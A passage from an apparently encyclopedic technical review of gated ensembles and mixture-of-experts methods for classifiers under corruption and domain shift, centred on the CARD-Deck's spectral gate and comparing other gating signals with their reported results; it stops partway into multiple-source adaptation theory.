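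As of May 2026, the CARD-Deck is still at the top of *RobustBench*'s list of downloadable models for both CIFAR-10-C, with 92.78% accuracy, and CIFAR-100-C, with 71.08%. A single network from the same 2021 work is second on CIFAR-10-C, with 90.94%, and a deck of networks with one-bit weights is third, with 90.15%. The ImageNet-C list does not include a CARD-Deck.

These rankings are weak evidence that the method is still the best available, because RobustBench's corruption lists include no models from after 2022. As of September 2025, RobustBench's code had last been changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The deck may have kept first place because researchers stopped submitting models for this test.

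It is also unclear whether the top entry uses the gate. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists accuracies of 79.93% on uncorrupted images and 71.08% on corrupted ones. These are closer to the paper's results for the averaged version of the best deck (80.1% and 71.1%) than for the gated version (80.6% and 71.3%). The CIFAR-10 figures are less informative because the listed accuracy on uncorrupted images, 96.56%, is closer to that of the averaged deck, while the 92.78% on corrupted images is slightly closer to that of the gated deck.

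### The gate compared with plain averaging

For the best deck, the difference of 0.05 points amounts to 375 of the 750,000 images in CIFAR-10-C. The true gain could be anywhere from zero to 0.1 points, because Diffenderfer and colleagues report the averaged result to one decimal place (92.7%) and the gated result to two (92.75%).

They also tested three other ways of pruning. *Weight rewinding*, which they label LTH after the "lottery ticket hypothesis", resembles LRR but also returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training. *Edgepopup* and *Biprop* start with a random network and learn which of its weights to keep, without training the weights themselves. In these experiments, each remaining weight could take only two values, so it needed only one bit of memory.

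The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in per cent for decks with about 95% of the weights removed:

| Deck | Four models, averaged | Four models, gated | Six models, averaged | Six models, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, LRR | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| ResNet-18, LTH | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-18, Biprop | 88.9 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-18, Edgepopup | 87.7 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
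| WideResNet-18, LRR | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.75 |
| WideResNet-18, Edgepopup | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

The gate improved results by 0.1 to 0.2 points at every pruning level for ResNet-18 decks pruned by LRR. The improvement was larger with Edgepopup, up to 1.8 points with four models and 1.5 with six.

The gains are small but consistent. The main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results include 56 decks of four or six models, and the gate improved accuracy on corrupted images in 55 of them and left it unchanged in the other. Many of these decks share networks, and all use the same kind of gate on the same corruptions, so they are far from 56 independent tests. Still, random variation alone would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

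The results are more mixed on uncorrupted images. The gate raised the best CIFAR-100 deck's accuracy from 80.1% to 80.6% but lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points in several others. When the gate selects the AugMix group for these images, it removes the weaker Gaussian networks from the average but also leaves fewer networks to cancel out one another's errors.

#### Why averaging comes so close

The results for individual corruptions suggest why plain averaging is hard to improve on. The figures below are for ResNet-18 networks with about 80% of their weights removed by LRR.

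| Corruption | One AugMix network (%) | One Gaussian network (%) | Average of three of each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78.5 | 91.7 | 88.8 |
| Contrast | 92.1 | 68.8 | 90.5 |
| Fog | 93.2 | 79.8 | 92.3 |
| Glass blur | 81.3 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| Pixelation | 89.4 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| JPEG compression | 88.7 | 90.9 | 92.1 |

Where one kind of network is far better, averaging is less accurate than choosing that kind, but the loss is smaller than one might expect. On the contrast corruption, the Gaussian network is 23 points worse than the AugMix network, yet an average that includes three Gaussian networks is only 1.6 points below a single AugMix network. Presumably the Gaussian networks are often unsure when they are wrong, or disagree with one another, so the AugMix networks still determine most of the answers.

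Where the two kinds of model are about equally good, averaging them works better than using either kind alone. Choosing one kind loses this advantage, though averaging the models within that kind recovers part of it. Over all 15 corruptions, the gains from choosing and from averaging are nearly equal.

Unlike the other decks, Edgepopup decks with 95% of the weights removed do not benefit from averaging. One AugMix network has an accuracy of 87.8% on CIFAR-10-C, while the average of two AugMix and two Gaussian networks has 87.7%. This leaves more room for a gate to improve accuracy. Diffenderfer and colleagues do not give results by corruption for these decks, so it is hard to tell why averaging works less well for them.

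The results also lack an important control, a deck of only AugMix networks. The gate picks the AugMix group for most corruptions other than noise, so a gated deck of six often just averages three AugMix networks. Measuring what the gate adds over always using those three networks would require their results on all 15 corruptions.

### The baseline for two-model decks

Diffenderfer and colleagues report that with decks of two models, the gate gains 1 to 2 points over averaging, far more than it gains with most larger decks. However, the figures for individual corruptions raise doubts about the baseline.

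The table compares ResNet-18 networks pruned by weight rewinding, with about 80% of their weights removed:

| Corruption | AugMix network alone (%) | Gaussian network alone (%) | Averaged deck of two (%) | Averaged deck of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80.5 | 91.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Impulse noise | 85.3 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 88.9 |
| Glass blur | 80.9 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Motion blur | 93.1 | 82.5 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
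| Contrast | 91.4 | 69.5 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| JPEG compression | 88.3 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Mean of all 15 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 91.0 |

The averaged deck of two performs almost identically to the AugMix network alone, with the same results on nine of the 15 corruptions and differences of at most 0.4 points on the rest. The Gaussian network is 11 points better than the AugMix network on Gaussian noise and 22 points worse on contrast, but adding it to the deck changes neither result. In the deck of four, the Gaussian networks raise accuracy on Gaussian noise by seven points and lower it on contrast by one.

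Biprop shows the same pattern at this level of pruning, with 13 of its 15 figures matching those of the AugMix network. With LRR, seven match exactly, and the largest difference is 1.5 points. Some of the more heavily pruned decks match less closely. When weight rewinding had removed about 90% of the weights, the averaged pair scored 83.2% on impulse noise, below both the AugMix network (86.5%) and the Gaussian one (88.5%).

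In the Edgepopup decks, the averaged pair has exactly the same accuracy as the Gaussian network alone. At 90% pruning, both score 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on CIFAR-10-C. At 95%, both score 92.6% and 84.3%. The AugMix networks score about three points higher on CIFAR-10-C at both pruning levels.

Diffenderfer and colleagues do not explain these coincidences. When two networks disagree, averaging their probabilities tends to favour the more confident one, so a true average could match the AugMix network if that network were nearly always more confident. For Edgepopup, the same would have to hold for the Gaussian network. The published results do not include the networks' confidence, so the cause remains unknown.

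If the baseline is in effect a single network, the reported gain is the gated pair's improvement over one of its members. For the networks in the table, the gated pair reaches 90.4% on CIFAR-10-C, one point above the AugMix network alone. This gain is useful because the pair still runs only one network per image, but it does not show that choosing between two networks is better than averaging them.

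The choice of baseline matters even more for Edgepopup. At 90% pruning, the gated pair scores 89.2%, four points above the reported average but only 1.2 points above the AugMix network, the better of its two members.

#### How much the gate might really gain

The decks of four allow a rough estimate of how a true average of two would perform. For weight rewinding at 80% pruning, the gated deck rises from 90.4% with two networks to 91.2% with four. The plain average of four has 91.0%, so if averaging also gained 0.8 points from doubling the number of networks, an average of two would have about 90.2%. The gate's advantage would then be about 0.2 points instead of 1.0.

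The estimate rests on an untested assumption and may favour the gate, because each extra network usually helps less than the one before. Doubling the deck from two networks to four raises the number in use from one to two with gating, and from two to four with averaging. The step from two to four would normally bring a smaller gain, which would put the true figure for averaging two networks above 90.2%.

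A further problem is that two-model WideResNet-18 decks can do worse than one of their own members. With Edgepopup and 90% of the weights removed, the gated pair scores only 86.2% on CIFAR-10-C, although the AugMix network alone scores at least 88.6%. The corresponding Biprop deck also scores 86.2%, against at least 88.3% for its AugMix network. Since the gate uses only the images, it should make the same choices for these decks as for the ResNet-18 ones, where the gated pairs did better than either member. Diffenderfer and colleagues do not comment on this difference either.

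The results for four and six models are therefore better evidence about the gate than those for two. They show a small gain for the most accurate decks and a larger one for some decks with one-bit weights.

### Running cost

The gate has a clearer advantage in computation. Plain averaging runs every network on every image, while the gated deck runs only half of them. From the number of networks run, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate that the gated deck is about twice as fast.

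The saving looks larger if one compares decks with similar accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-18 networks with about 80% of their weights removed by LRR:

| System | Networks stored | Networks run per image | Memory (megabits) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AugMix network | 1 | 1 | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| Gated deck of two | 2 | 1 | 143 | 90.9 |
| Gated deck of four | 4 | 2 | 286 | 91.8 |
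| Averaged deck of four | 4 | 4 | 286 | 91.7 |
| Gated deck of six | 6 | 3 | 429 | 92.0 |
| Averaged deck of six | 6 | 6 | 429 | 91.9 |

The gated deck of four is within 0.1 points of the averaged deck of six in accuracy, but runs a third as many networks and uses two thirds of the memory. For someone with limited computing resources, this saving may matter more than the difference in accuracy between gating and averaging the same deck.

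The gate needs little computation. A Fourier transform of a 32×32-pixel CIFAR image takes tens of thousands of arithmetic operations per colour channel, whereas a ResNet-18 takes hundreds of millions per image. The gate searches for the nearest stored spectrum only once per batch for each augmentation.

The time the gate saves depends on the hardware. If a machine can run all six networks at once, running only three saves energy but may not give an answer any sooner. Waiting for a full batch can also take more time than the gate saves. A busy server may collect 100 images in a fraction of a second, but a wildlife camera that takes one picture an hour would need more than four days.

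The gate doesn't reduce memory, because the deck must keep every network ready for the next batch. The deck must also store the reference spectra, which the published memory figures leave out. If each spectrum had 16 frequency bands and each number took 32 bits, the 10,000 stored spectra would take about 5 megabits. That is negligible next to the 429 megabits of the largest deck in the table. But it would be more than the memory for six ResNet-18 networks with one-bit weights, pruned by 95% with Edgepopup, which take 3.35 megabits together.

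Even so, the gate is most useful in this small deck. It raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 88.4% with plain averaging to 89.9%, slightly above the 89.2% of an unpruned AugMix ResNet-18 that takes up 358 megabits.

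## Other signals for choosing or weighting specialists

The CARD-Deck's gate compares frequency spectra, but a gate can use any quantity that helps predict which specialist will do well. Some gates compare learned features, or measure how well a small model can reconstruct the input. Others are neural networks trained to produce the weights. Some gates ignore the input and use the specialists' predictions to estimate which specialist is still working.

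### Distance in a learned feature space

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and similar inputs tend to have similar features. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts* (Guo, Shah and Barzilay, 2018) used distances between features to weight classifiers of product reviews. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product without any labels for that kind, using labelled reviews of three other kinds.

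All the classifiers share one network $E$ that computes the features, and each kind of product has its own output layer. The distance from a new review $x$ to a source domain $S$ is a *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d(x,S)=\sqrt{(E(x)-\mu^S)^\top M^S\,(E(x)-\mu^S)},$$

where $\mu^S$ is the average of the domain's features and the matrix $M^S$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts. In the traditional version, $M^S$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so a difference counts for less in directions where the domain's own samples vary widely. Guo and colleagues learned $M^S$ during training instead, because the inverse is slow to compute and numerically unstable.

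The gate turns each distance into a confidence score $e(x,S)$, and the weights are

$$\alpha(x,S_i)=\frac{\exp e(x,S_i)}{\sum_j \exp e(x,S_j)}.$$

The obvious score is $-d(x,S)$, which gives more weight to nearer domains. But if a domain has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its average lies between the two groups, close to where the classifier is least certain. A review at exactly that point would have distance zero and get the highest possible score. Guo and colleagues therefore measured the distances to the domain's positive reviews, $S^+$, and negative reviews, $S^-$, separately:

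$$e(x,S)=\lvert d(x,S^+)-d(x,S^-)\rvert.$$

A review at distances 1 and 5 scores 4, while one at distances 3 and 3 scores 0.

They learned the distances without labels from the new domain by treating each source domain in turn as the new one and training the weighted combination of the other domains' specialists to label it correctly.

The test used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 2,000 labelled reviews in each category, and treated each category in turn as the new domain. The gated system averaged 84.3% accuracy, against 83.2% for one model trained on all three other categories and 82.3% for the best model trained on a single category. Guo and colleagues also used unlabelled reviews from the new domain to make the features more alike across domains. This improved every method but cut the gate's lead over the single model trained on all three categories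 from 1.2 points to 0.6. On a second sample of reviews, the lead shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2. Guo and colleagues suggest that aligning the domains removes some of the differences that the distances depend on.

The gate helped more in a second task, labelling parts of speech, where one source was unhelpful. Guo and colleagues trained on emails, weblogs and Twitter posts and tested on three other kinds of web text. Including Twitter lowered the single model's average accuracy from 89.8% to 88.8%, whereas the gated system reached 90.2% with it. In a version that also used unlabelled text from the new domain, Twitter's average weight was only 5% to 6%. That weight was nearly the same for all three kinds of test text, so a static blend that mostly left out Twitter might have done about as well. Guo and colleagues did not test a static blend or a plain average of the same classifiers.

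### Reconstruction error

A feature-distance gate learned in this way needs data from all its domains at once. *Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) is designed to learn image tasks one after another without keeping old training images. For each task, it trains an expert and a small *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. A short code can capture only the kinds of variation found in the training data, so a large rebuilding error suggests that an image belongs to another task.

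The autoencoders work on features from a pretrained AlexNet and use a code of 100 numbers. If $r_i$ is the rebuilding error of autoencoder $i$, the gate computes

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(-r_i/2)}{\sum_j\exp(-r_j/2)}$$

and sends the image to the expert with the highest value. With two autoencoders and errors of 4 and 8, the first expert gets a probability of 0.88. Only the chosen expert has to be in memory, which matters because each expert takes about 220 megabytes and each autoencoder about 28.

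The errors must be comparable across autoencoders, so Aljundi and colleagues rescaled the inputs to all of them by the mean and spread of ImageNet. The usual practice of using the mean and spread of each network's own training data would put each error on a different scale.

With three tasks (indoor scenes, birds and flowers), the gate picked the right expert for 99.2% of test images. They then added cars, aircraft and human actions:

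| System for six tasks | Average accuracy (%) | Human actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every expert and use the most confident | 48.7 | 8.2 |
| One network trained on all six tasks | 66.5 | 47.6 |
| Expert Gate | 67.3 | 49.5 |

The gate identified the right task for 97.6% of images on average, compared with 97.8% for a classifier trained on data from all six tasks together. However, birds and aircraft are much easier to tell apart than two kinds of blur. The experts also have different sets of labels, so a wrong choice nearly always means a wrong answer, whereas a wrongly chosen specialist may still be right when the specialists share labels, as in the CARD-Deck.

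Another experiment comes closer to domain shift. The task was to predict the next three frames of a driving video in one of three settings: a highway, a residential area or a city. Expert Gate had an average pixel error of 23.4, compared with 23.8 for one network trained on all three settings. For the residential and city videos, the test frames came from the same recordings as the training frames, so the gate was not tested on new streets.

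### A trained gating network

Jacobs and colleagues (1991) trained a network to produce the weights directly instead of specifying a distance or an error. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to altered CIFAR-10 images. Its gate is a ResNet-18, like each expert, and has one output per expert. These outputs replace the confidence scores in Guo and colleagues' formula for the weights, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

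One expert specialises in unaltered images, and others in fog, snow and *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues used two kinds of adversarial perturbation. One limits the change to any single pixel (to 6/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range), and the other limits the overall size of the change (to 0.5 or 1.0). They also used two strengths each of fog and snow.

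After training the experts, Xu and colleagues trained the gate together with each expert's last layer, using different attacks in turn. The results below are for the version that covers both attacks and weather. The attack is PGD, which changes the image in small steps that increase the network's error. The middle column shows the better of two single networks trained on all the perturbations.

| Test images | Matching expert (%) | Single network (%) | MoRE (%) |
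|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3 | 69.9 | 83.1 |
| Attack, overall size limited | 48.0 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| Attack, each pixel limited | 48.0 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Fog | 88.4 | 60.8 | 65.2 |
| Snow | 82.7 | 53.0 | 62.0 |

MoRE beats the single network in every row, but it is 23 points worse than the fog expert on fog and 21 points worse than the snow expert on snow. Xu and colleagues' claim that it performs about as well as the matching experts, or sometimes better, therefore doesn't hold for weather. The gate may have put too much weight on the other experts, or retraining the last layers may have damaged the weather experts. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations or include a plain average of the experts.

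Unlike a fixed statistic such as the CARD-Deck's, a trained gate can in principle learn which differences between images matter for accuracy, but what it learns depends on its training examples. Xu and colleagues tested MoRE at the larger of the two strengths used in training, so their results don't show how well the gate works on perturbations it wasn't trained on. Running the gate also takes as much computation as running one of the experts.

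### Stored signatures of earlier domains

In *continual test-time adaptation*, a model keeps adjusting itself to a stream of unlabelled data whose domain changes. Adjusting to fog can undo an earlier adjustment to noise. One remedy is to create specialists during testing by saving each adjustment with a signature of the data that produced it, and to reload each one when similar data arrive.

Baek, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IMSE*, made the saved adjustments small by changing only a few numbers in each layer. A layer's weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of fixed patterns, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ called a singular value:

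$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

IMSE adjusts the strengths and keeps the patterns $u_i v_i^\top$ fixed. Baek and colleagues call the full set of strengths a "spectral code", which is unrelated to the frequency spectrum of an image. Each code and its signature take up about 0.33 megabytes, compared with 330 megabytes for the whole model.

The gate compares the signatures, not the codes. A signature $\phi$ consists of the mean and variance of each of $C$ feature channels near the start of the network. The distance between two signatures is

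$$D(\phi,\phi')=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[\phi_i\|\phi'_i]+\mathrm{KL}[\phi'_i\|\phi_i]\Big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in AugMix. When a new batch is too far from the running average of recent batches, IMSE saves the current code. It then loads the stored code with the closest signature and continues adapting from there.

Baek and colleagues tested this on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one after another, with 5,000 images of each and no signal when the corruption changed. Adaptation alone raised average accuracy from 50.1% to 62.2%, and storing and reloading codes raised it to 64.4%. Each corruption appeared only once, so reloading presumably helped by starting from the code for a related corruption, such as Gaussian noise for shot noise, or by going back to the original model.

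In a second test, the severity of each corruption rose and fell gradually. When Baek and colleagues doubled the distance needed to signal a new domain, the F1 score for detecting domain changes fell from 0.77 to 0.28, where 1 means no missed changes or false alarms. Classification accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 74.9% to 75.6%. When changes were abrupt, better detection generally went with better accuracy. A gate's success at identifying domains is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it improves classification accuracy.

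Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, used a frequency signature. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert each image to greyscale, compute the strengths of its striped patterns and keep only a square block of the lowest frequencies.
2. Average these blocks over the batch.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from this average to each domain found so far, using the domain's own mean and covariance.
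4. If even the nearest domain is too far away, create a new expert. Otherwise, use the expert for the nearest domain and update that domain's mean and covariance.
5. Combine the chosen expert's output with that of a shared expert that adapts to every domain.

This statistic uses only low frequencies, whereas the CARD-Deck's depends mostly on high ones. It also keeps the direction and overall strength of the patterns, so it can reflect a drop in contrast, which the CARD-Deck's scaling cancels. Replacing the low frequencies with high ones, the full spectrum, a colour histogram or network features lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C.

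Zhao and colleagues also used the 15 corruptions in sequence at the highest severity, and compared several ways of choosing the expert:

| System | Domains found | Error on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Told when the corruption changes | 15 | 39.7 |
| Full gate | 7 | 40.2 |
| Ordinary distance instead of Mahalanobis | 12 | 41.3 |
| Shared expert only | – | 43.1 |
| Random choice of expert | 7 | 46.6 |

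The gate grouped 15 corruptions into seven domains, and its error was only half a point higher than when every change was known. Together, the gate and the domain experts reduced the error by 2.9 points compared with the shared expert alone. The 6.4-point reduction compared with random choice overstates the gate's benefit, because random choice is worse than having no domain experts.

Saved specialists should help most when domains return. To test this, Zhao and colleagues ran their method through four variants of ImageNet three times. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, the method's error fell from 38.4% in the first round to 32.1% in the third. The error of ViDA, an earlier method that adapts one shared set of parameters, rose from 41.2% to 46.8%.

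### Text similarity in language models

For language models, the usual input statistic is an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) grouped a large body of text into clusters and trained a separate language model on each. At test time, their system combined the predictions of only some of these models.

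Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, used many more experts, up to 1,000. Each expert is an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights for one shared model. The gate compares the embedding $\phi^*$ of the user's prompt with $\phi_k$, the average embedding of cluster $k$. All these lists have length one, and the weight of expert $k$ is

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert\phi^*-\phi_k\rVert^2/2\beta\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-\lVert\phi^*-\phi_j\rVert^2/2\beta\big)}.$$

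The weights fall quickly with distance, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. If two clusters are at squared distances of 0.4 and 0.8 from the prompt, the nearer expert gets 7.4 times the weight of the other with $\beta=0.1$, and 55 times with $\beta=0.05$. Bertolissi and colleagues then subtract 0.01 from every weight and set any negative results to zero, which removes most of the experts. They rescale the remaining weights to add up to one.

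The system then averages the parameters of the remaining adapters using these weights and runs the single merged model. This takes less computation than running each expert and combining their predictions. With ten experts, selecting, loading and merging take about 115 milliseconds, whereas fine-tuning the model for each prompt with 100 training steps takes about 15 seconds.

Bertolissi and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). These are their results for 100 experts based on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model:

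| Model | Wikipedia | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.67 | 2.61 |
| One model fine-tuned on the whole collection | 7.85 | 2.58 |
| Closest expert only | 7.67 | 2.55 |
| Ten experts, parameters merged | 7.51 | 2.49 |
| Ten experts, predictions combined | 7.51 | 2.46 |
| Fine-tuning afresh for each prompt | 7.56 | 2.44 |

Soft weighting over ten experts did better than hard selection of one. In a test with 1,000 experts, Bertolissi and colleagues gave the closest experts equal weights instead of similarity-based ones, and the results were clearly worse. On Wikipedia, merging several experts with equal weights was no better than using one. This is more direct evidence for similarity weighting than the other studies of input signals provide, though the comparison covers only experts that similarity had already selected.

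The test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, so there was no domain shift. The benefit was smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where merging 15 experts raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.0%.

### Reliability estimated from the models' outputs

A gate can also choose or weight models using their predictions rather than the input. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (St-Aubin and Shelhamer, 2026) does this for pairs of image classifiers that adapt during testing. The main pair is a large vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a much smaller ResNet-50. Both adapt with Tent, which adjusts some of a network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. Tent often raises accuracy, but it can also make a network confident in wrong answers until it assigns almost every input to a few classes, a failure known as *collapse*.

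The gate scores each model on 256 images at a time. Let $P$ be the table of its predicted probabilities, with one row for each of $b$ images and one column for each of $K$ classes. The score is

$$r=\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{b\,\min(b,K)}},$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_*$, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of the table's singular values. The score is high when the predictions are confident and also spread over many classes. Two images and two classes are enough to show this:

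| Predictions for the two images | Score |
|---|---|
| Certain of a different class for each | 1.00 |
| Certain of the same class for both | 0.71 |
| Undecided on both | 0.50 |

The large model's weight is

$$w_L=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{r_L}{1-r_L}-\ln\frac{r_S}{1-r_S}\right]\right),\qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the small model gets the rest. The gap is between the log-odds of the two scores, not the scores themselves. Suppose the large model scores 0.8 and the small one 0.4. Their log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, a gap of 1.79. St-Aubin and Shelhamer set $\beta=0.25$, which gives $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.45)=0.61$, so the large model gets 61% of the weight. If the small model's score drops to 0.1, the large model's weight rises only to 71%. A larger $\beta$ brings the gate closer to hard selection: with $\beta=4$, the original gap of 1.79 would give the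 large model 99.9%.

These weights multiply the networks' raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. A very confident model has large raw scores, so it can still strongly influence the combined prediction when its weight is low.

#### Results on ImageNet-C

St-Aubin and Shelhamer tested two pairs of models on all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, with 50,000 images of each. They reset both models before each new corruption. The second pair replaces the ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which is more prone to collapse. The fixed combination is a blend fitted to labelled images with four other corruptions.

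| Pair and form of adaptation | Fixed combination (%) | Gate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT and ResNet-50, no adaptation by Tent | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT and ResNet-50, each adapts to its own predictions | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| ViT and ResNet-50, both adapt to the joint prediction | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| ViT and ConvNeXt-T, no adaptation | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| ViT and ConvNeXt-T, each adapts to its own predictions | 43.2 | 45.8 |
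| ViT and ConvNeXt-T, both adapt to the joint prediction | 38.6 | 44.1 |

The gate helps when one of the two models collapses, but makes little difference or does slight harm when both are stable. When each model adapted to its own predictions, the gate improved the ConvNeXt-T pair by 11.5 points on frost, one of four corruptions on which ConvNeXt-T on its own fell below 10% accuracy. The gate could not restore accuracy when both models collapsed, as this pair did on fog.

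For models that do not adapt, weighting them separately for each corruption gained little. St-Aubin and Shelhamer used the test labels to find the best weighting of the ViT and ResNet-50 for each corruption and reached 46.8%, only 0.7 points above the static blend. The data used to fit the blend mattered more for the ViT and ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt-T is slightly better than the ViT on uncorrupted images but much worse on corrupted ones. A blend fitted to uncorrupted images gave ConvNeXt-T too much weight and reached 38.1%, below the ViT alone at 40.4%. Fitting the blend to the four other corruptions raised the result to 41.0%.

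The same score can signal when to restore a collapsed model. In a stream of all 15 corruptions without scheduled resets, the pair with the ResNet-50 reached 50.4%. Restoring a model whenever its score dropped sharply raised this to 54.5%, while the same number of resets at random times gave 51.6%. The 54.5% result used lower thresholds than those chosen on the four other corruptions. The original thresholds gave 54.1%, slightly below the 54.4% of an earlier reset method.

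#### Disagreement between two speech predictors

Kumar, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Expert Routing for Text-Only Domain Adaptation of Factorized Transducer ASR*, gated a speech recogniser through the disagreement between two of its parts. The recogniser includes a predictor that estimates the next piece of text from the words so far. Kumar and colleagues made a second copy of this predictor and fine-tuned it on text from retail and telecommunications calls. If the original gives probabilities $p^0$ and the fine-tuned copy gives $p^1$, the system uses

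$$p=p^0+\gamma\,(p^1-p^0).$$

A small network calculates $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, from the difference $p^1-p^0$ alone. If the original gives "SIM" a probability of 0.1, the copy gives it 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, then the resulting probability is 0.3.

The table shows the percentage of words the system got wrong:

| Predictor | Retail | Telecommunications | Original domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 20.9 | 12.9 |
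| Fine-tuned copy | 16.9 | 16.1 | 14.0 |
| Static blend, $\gamma=0.4$ | 17.2 | 17.1 | 12.9 |
| Gate | 16.9 | 16.6 | 12.9 |

The gate beats the static blend by 0.3 and 0.5 points on the new domains and matches it on the old one. Kumar and colleagues used recordings from the new domains to choose the blend. The gate didn't need these recordings, but they trained it on text from the same domains.

Where the two predictors disagreed strongly, the average $\gamma$ was 0.65 for retail and 0.69 for telecommunications, but 0.36 in the original domain. Disagreements of the same size led to different weights, so the gate must also depend on which words the predictors disagreed about. It has therefore partly learned to recognise the domain, although it uses only outputs.

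### What the input looks like and which model is working

Apart from the last two, these gates mostly measure what the input looks like. Such a gate can run before any specialist, so the system has to run only the specialists it selects. But its measurement doesn't change when a specialist performs badly. If a noise specialist collapses while adapting, noisy images still match its training data, so the gate keeps selecting it. Guo and colleagues' score for reviews is a partial exception, because it drops for reviews near the boundary between positive and negative, where a classifier is likely to make mistakes.

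Each input signal also has its own weakness. Feature distances depend on what the feature network has learned to distinguish, and averaging a domain's features can hide different groups within it. An autoencoder may reconstruct an unfamiliar image well if it is simple. A trained gate cannot reliably weight experts for perturbations it was not trained on. Matching a stored signature can retrieve an adjustment that was already poor when it was saved. Text embeddings mostly reflect a prompt's subject, but the best expert may depend on the kind of reasoning the prompt requires.

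Output signals can show that a model is failing, but the system usually has to run every model to get them. They can also make a model look accurate when it is confidently wrong. In Expert Gate's six-task test, choosing the most confident expert was almost 19 points less accurate than choosing by reconstruction error. When Zhao and colleagues created a new expert whenever the model's confidence jumped, they got 26 experts and an error of 50.2%, ten points higher than with their frequency signature.

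St-Aubin and Shelhamer measured how well differences in average confidence tracked differences in accuracy between the ViT and the ResNet-50. The correlation was 0.62 while both models were stable but −0.68 when the adaptation rate was high enough to make them collapse, so a gate based on confidence would have favoured the worse model. For the nuclear-norm score, the correlation was 0.67 while the models were stable and 0.97 when they collapsed.

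The nuclear-norm score avoids this error because it also increases with the variety of the predictions, but varied predictions are a good sign only if the images are varied. Suppose a camera records two cats in a row. A model that predicts "cat" for both with full confidence scores 0.71. A model that predicts "cat" and then "dog", also with full confidence, scores 1.00, so the gate gives more weight to the model that is wrong.

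## When similarity is a sound reason to choose a model

A gate that selects by similarity relies on the assumption that a specialist makes fewer mistakes on data like its own training data. The theory of *multiple-source adaptation* covers when this assumption justifies the choice. It deals with combining models from several source domains so that they work on a target domain, and its main result supports weighting each model by how common the input is in that model's own domain.

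### A two-point example

*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) gives a small example in which every static blend fails. There are only two possible inputs, a and b. Domain A contains only a, whose correct output is 0, and domain B contains only b, whose correct output is 1. A's specialist always answers 0 and B's always answers 1, so each is perfect on its own domain.

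The test data are an even mixture of the two domains. A static blend with weight $w$ on A's specialist answers $1-w$ every time. It is off by $1-w$ on a and by $w$ on b, so its average absolute error is

$$\tfrac12(1-w)+\tfrac12 w=\tfrac12,$$

whatever the value of $w$. By contrast, a gate that weights each specialist by the density of its domain at the input uses A's specialist on a and B's on b, and makes no errors. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, show that static blends also fail under squared error, where the best one still has an average error of 1/4.

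The example is extreme because each specialist is always wrong outside its own domain. In the CARD-Deck, the Gaussian networks still classify about 70% of low-contrast images correctly, and averaging them with the AugMix networks lowers accuracy only slightly. A single network trained on both domains could also solve the two-point problem, so the example supports using a gate instead of a static blend, but not using several networks instead of one.

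### The density-weighted rule

Let $D_k(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in domain $k$, and let $h_k(x)$ be the prediction of that domain's specialist. The rule that Mansour and colleagues propose is

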